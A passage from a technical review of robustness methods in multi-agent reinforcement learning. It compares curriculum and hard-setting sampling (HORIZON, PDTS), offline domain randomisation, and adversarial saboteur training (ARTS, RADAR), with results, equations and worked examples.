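| GRAM, a method with an adaptation module | 60.7 | 70.0 | 51.0 | 22.7 |
| One policy trained to copy single-group experts | 45.4 | 78.0 | 49.1 | 16.5 |
| ADR, another adaptive method | 50.0 | 54.7 | 34.9 | 14.7 |

Surprisingly, when all seven parameter groups were changed in testing, the policy trained with wider ranges for only four of them (motors, mass, pushes and centre of mass) did better than the policy trained with wider ranges for all seven. Bai and colleagues suggest that widening the other three used up training on variations the robot could already handle. The seven-group policy did better, however, when only ground contact, inertia or starting position changed.

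Each expert that the copying policy learned from could handle a wider range in its own group than the seven-group policy could. The copying policy still succeeded in only 16.5% of the combined tests. Learning to handle each change separately was therefore not enough, which is a reason to vary sight range, communication range and capabilities together in at least some episodes.

Bai and colleagues chose the four groups using the same family of tests that produced these results, which could favour those groups. When they checked other combinations, the four-group policy still did better on those closest to its training, but the seven-group policy was slightly better on a few others. In their paper, "out-of-distribution" means beyond normal operating conditions, so some test values may lie inside the ranges HORIZON reached in training. They also did not fully tune GRAM or ADR for the task, so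 tuning could explain part of the difference, as Li and colleagues' results would suggest.

Bai and colleagues also tested a real Go2 robot with locked knees, 15 cm leg extensions and loads of 3 to 5 kg. A policy trained near normal conditions mostly could not walk under these changes. They present HORIZON's runs as successful but give no success rates.

Some adaptive methods widen the range on a timetable, regardless of how well the policy performs. Kadokawa and colleagues tried one that widened the excavator's ranges as training data accumulated, and its success rate stayed at about 30% or below. Their own method trained the policy first without soil, then with flat soil, and finally with heaps, moving on only when the policy succeeded often enough. Its success rate passed 90% within three days. The two methods differed in the task as well as the timing, so we can't tell from this comparison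 how much waiting for success helped.

For a StarCraft team, the same approach could start near the normal sight range and extend to shorter ones. Designers would have to decide whether to widen the range of sampled values for every agent at once, and a setting that one agent can handle might still break the team's coordination. This problem did not arise in HORIZON because it trained only one robot.

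### Seeking hard settings

Another approach is to train on the settings where the policy does worst. Running the policy at every candidate setting to find them would be expensive, so Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Robust*, use a second network to predict the results. Their method, PDTS, works as follows:

1. Draw a large pool of candidate settings, 64 times as many as the next round of training needs.
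2. Use the second network to predict how badly the current policy would do at each one. The prediction includes some randomness, which reflects the network's uncertainty.
3. Select a batch of settings that are both hard and different from each other.
4. Train the policy on that batch, then update the second network with the actual results.

With $\hat\ell_i$ for the predicted loss at setting $\xi_i$, the selected batch $T$ approximately maximises

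$$\sum_{i\in T}\hat\ell_i+\gamma_{\text{div}}\sum_{i,j\in T}\lVert\xi_i-\xi_j\rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma_{\text{div}}$ controls how much variety counts. This is almost the reverse of DSR's bandit, which favours the sight ranges where a team does best.

The second term keeps the settings in a batch from being nearly identical. Suppose sight range varies from 3 to 9, shorter is always harder, and each batch needs ten settings. If the method picks the hardest ten from a pool of 80, they all lie between 3 and about 3.75. From a pool of 640, they lie between 3 and about 3.1, so the team practises with almost the same sight range every time. Qu and colleagues prove that the chosen settings cluster more tightly as the pool grows, if difficulty has a single peak. MPTS, an earlier method without a variety term, did much worse in one task when its pool was eight times the batch size.

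In simulated control tasks with randomised physics, PDTS beat uniform sampling by more than 8% on the worst tenth of settings in all three tasks, and by 73% on the moon lander. It also reached uniform sampling's best average reward in fewer steps, 2.4 times as fast in the puck-pushing task and 1.3 times as fast on the lander. Engine strength ranged from 4 to 20 in training, and PDTS lost the least performance in tests outside that range (1 to 4 and 20 to 23), particularly with the weakest engines. Methods that concentrated on hard settings without ensuring variety did poorly on both average and worst-case reward in these tasks.

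The selection rule does not distinguish a setting the policy has yet to master from one where no policy could succeed. It would keep selecting an impossible sight range for training, because the predicted losses there would stay high. HORIZON handles this case better, because repeated failure stops the range from widening.

### Fitting the distribution to real data

The methods above choose settings without measuring how the real system behaves. Offline domain randomisation uses existing recordings from it:

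1. Record transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.
2. Start with a guess for the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ (the spread) of the simulator's parameters.
3. Calculate how probable the recorded transitions would be in simulators drawn from that distribution.
4. Adjust $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ to make the recordings more probable, and repeat until the fit stops improving.
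5. Train the policy on parameters drawn from the fitted distribution.

Fickinger and colleagues write the fitting problem as

$$\max_{\mu,\Sigma}\;\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{N}(\mu,\Sigma)}\big[P_\xi(s'_k\mid s_k,a_k)\big],$$

where $P_\xi(s'_k\mid s_k,a_k)$ is the probability that a simulator with parameters $\xi$ moves from state $s_k$ to $s'_k$ after action $a_k$. They prove that the fitted distribution converges on the true parameters as the number of recordings $N$ grows, under these assumptions:

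- One setting of the simulator matches the real system exactly, and the recordings show its full state.
- The parameters lie within known limits, and the simulator's probabilities are bounded and change continuously with the parameters.
- Each recorded transition has at least some minimum probability under every distribution the fit might consider.
- The recordings are independent samples.
- Only the true parameters can explain the recordings.

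They prove a stronger form of convergence by also assuming that a small change in $\mu$ or $\Sigma$ has a limited effect on the log-probability of any transition. The weaker form still holds if some of the other assumptions are relaxed. For example, the recordings can depend on each other if their statistical pattern is stable, and a few transitions can be very improbable.

The last assumption in the list is the hardest to meet in practice. If all units stayed within 5 of each other in every recorded battle, a sight range of 6 would explain the data as well as a range of 15. Fickinger and colleagues show that the fit then approaches the set of distributions that explain the recordings equally well, but more data of the same kind would not show which of them is right.

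Even when everything works, the guarantee covers the fitted distribution, not the performance of the resulting policy. With unlimited data, the fitted spread also shrinks to zero, so the method trains a policy for only the system it measured. That is ideal for an unknown but constant quantity, such as a robot's mass. But in the drone flights, some variation around the measured values worked much better than none, because the simulator did not match the real drone exactly.

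Sight range in fog changes between missions, so there is no single true value to fit. Recordings from many missions could produce a distribution with a useful spread, but the theorem about the true parameters does not cover that case. The theorem also assumes full information about the state, which members of a real team usually lack.

### Training against saboteurs

Adversarial training is the main alternative to randomisation. Researchers train opponents to find the team's weaknesses, so they do not have to specify in advance how the team might fail. *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Phan, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such method, ARTS, in a simulated factory where four or eight agents must share narrow conveyor belts as they move between machines to complete their jobs.

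For every agent, ARTS trains a normal policy and a saboteur policy that earns whatever reward the normal agents lose. In each episode, it randomly replaces a fixed share of the team with saboteurs. The normal agents cannot tell who has been replaced, so they have to learn behaviour that works with either kind of teammate. Phan and colleagues call the result resilience, but it is robustness by Li and colleagues' definitions because the saboteurs act throughout the episode.

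Teams that trained with three quarters of their members replaced coped well in tests where at least three quarters were saboteurs. In those tests, never more than half of the normal agents in cooperatively trained teams finished. However, the best share to replace in training depended on the learning algorithm and team size, and the designer would have to know that share in advance.

RADAR removes that choice. Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021), in *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, describe the procedure:

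1. Draw the share of saboteurs uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Play ten episodes with that share, choosing at random which agents to replace each time.
3. Update the normal policies after one set of ten episodes and the saboteurs after the next, then draw a new share.

RADAR combines domain randomisation with worst-case training. The number of saboteurs $k$ is random, but their behaviour is as harmful as training can make it:

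$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\sigma}\;\mathbb{E}_{k\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p(\tau\mid\pi,\sigma,k)}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the saboteurs' policy and the rewards are those of the normal agents. Because the rewards of each side are split by simple addition among however many agents are present, the same method works for any number of saboteurs.

Phan and colleagues compared RADAR with ordinary cooperative methods in two sizes of the factory and two sizes of a hunting game, with 20 training runs each. For the tests, they trained separate saboteurs and used them to replace a quarter, half or three quarters of the team. RADAR had the best worst-case score in every setting except the smallest hunt, where ordinary methods did about as well. When unfamiliar but cooperative agents replaced half the team, RADAR scored slightly below the best ordinary method in three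 settings and above all the ordinary methods in the 16-agent factory.

The test saboteurs came from versions of the same training method, so they may have resembled the ones RADAR trained against. The experiments also did not include a team trained with teammates that break down at random, so they don't show whether the saboteurs needed to be trained at all. A saboteur that blocks a conveyor belt is a very different problem from short sight or a lost message, and Li and colleagues' results give little reason to expect robustness to the first to carry over to the others.

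### When worst-case training makes a team too cautious

ARTS made teams more robust, but in the eight-agent factory, those trained with many saboteurs completed less work alongside fully cooperative agents. Phan and colleagues describe their behaviour as somewhat conservative: the agents tried to avoid everyone because they could not recognise a saboteur.

A simple invented example shows when such caution is a mistake. An agent can take a short route that depends on a teammate moving aside, or a detour that depends on nobody. The short route always succeeds with a cooperative teammate and never with a saboteur, while the detour succeeds 70% of the time with either. If a share $q$ of teammates are saboteurs, the success rates are

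$$\text{short route: }1-q,\qquad \text{detour: }0.7,\qquad \text{able to tell: }1-0.3q.$$

The short route is better on average whenever $q$ is below 0.3. An agent given worst-case training takes the detour regardless of $q$, because the training does not account for how often saboteurs occur. If 5% of teammates are saboteurs, the detour succeeds 70% of the time and the short route 95%. An agent that could recognise saboteurs would succeed 98.5% of the time, benefiting from the extra information as a policy does when it is told its sight range.

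An adversary can also be so strong that the team learns very little. In one version of RADAR, a single normal agent faced only saboteurs. It improved fastest at first, but its performance declined as the saboteurs learned to block it. M3DDPG, in which each agent treats all its teammates as adversaries, did worst in every setting. To keep the team learning, designers can limit the adversary's power or include easier episodes.

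RADAR's published sampling rule includes fewer easy episodes than it appears to. It draws the share of agents that are saboteurs and rounds their number up, so almost every draw puts at least one saboteur in the team. A team of four is equally likely to have one, two, three or four. The normal agents therefore almost never practise as a complete team, and a quarter of the draws leave no normal agents to train. Drawing the number of saboteurs directly, from zero to one fewer than the size of the team, would fix both problems and might recover some of what RADAR loses with cooperative teammates.
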